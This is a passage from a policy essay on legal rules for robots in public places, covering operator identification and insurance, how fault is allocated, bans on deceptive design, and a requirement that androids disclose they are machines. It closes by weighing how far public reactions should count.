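The simplest step is to make the responsible company easy to identify. A pedestrian hit by a robot may not know who operates it, and the directive guarantees a business to sue over the supply of the product, not over its daily operation. Lawmakers could require every robot in a public place to display the operating company's name and a registration number like a car's. They could also require operators to carry insurance, with the insurer paying the victim first and recovering the money from the manufacturer later. Both rules would work for box-shaped and humanlike robots.

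Where jurors divide the fault, a statute could treat the robot's conduct as the conduct of the company that deployed it, so that the robot has no separate share of the fault that could be shifted to the victim. Nobody has tested whether jurors would follow such an instruction.

Rules against deceptive design can also be mostly the same whatever a machine looks like. A law could forbid design or advertising that suggests a machine has a safety ability it lacks. It would apply to both a humanoid with painted eyes and a wheeled box with fake sensors. The Machinery Regulation already bars sales literature that contradicts the safety instructions, but that rule doesn't cover a misleading face.

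Androids justify one rule based on appearance, because people could mistake them for humans. Lawmakers could require an android in a public place to identify itself as a machine and say whether a person is controlling it. This would close the gap in Article 50 for remotely operated androids and for robots whose safety system also handles conversation. The rule would need an exception for places where visitors already know the androids are machines, such as a robot exhibition. The burden would be small, since few working robots look human enough to need the rule.

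### Should public reactions count?

Someone might object that these proposals give too little weight to how people feel. If residents don't want androids on their streets, a council can reasonably keep them off without proving they are dangerous, just as it can limit neon signs. Residents' reactions are direct evidence of what they will accept, and European courts already consider what safety the public is entitled to expect.

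The objection is persuasive about where robots may go and how they should announce themselves, but much weaker about fault. The amount a company pays for a careless decision shouldn't depend on whether witnesses found its robot creepy or friendly.

Reactions to robots are also a poor basis for permanent rules because they can change. A change of wording was enough to alter them in the mine experiment, and they may change again as people get used to humanoids. A council that bans androids from a shopping street could set the ban to expire after two years, then survey residents again, along with people from a town that allowed androids.
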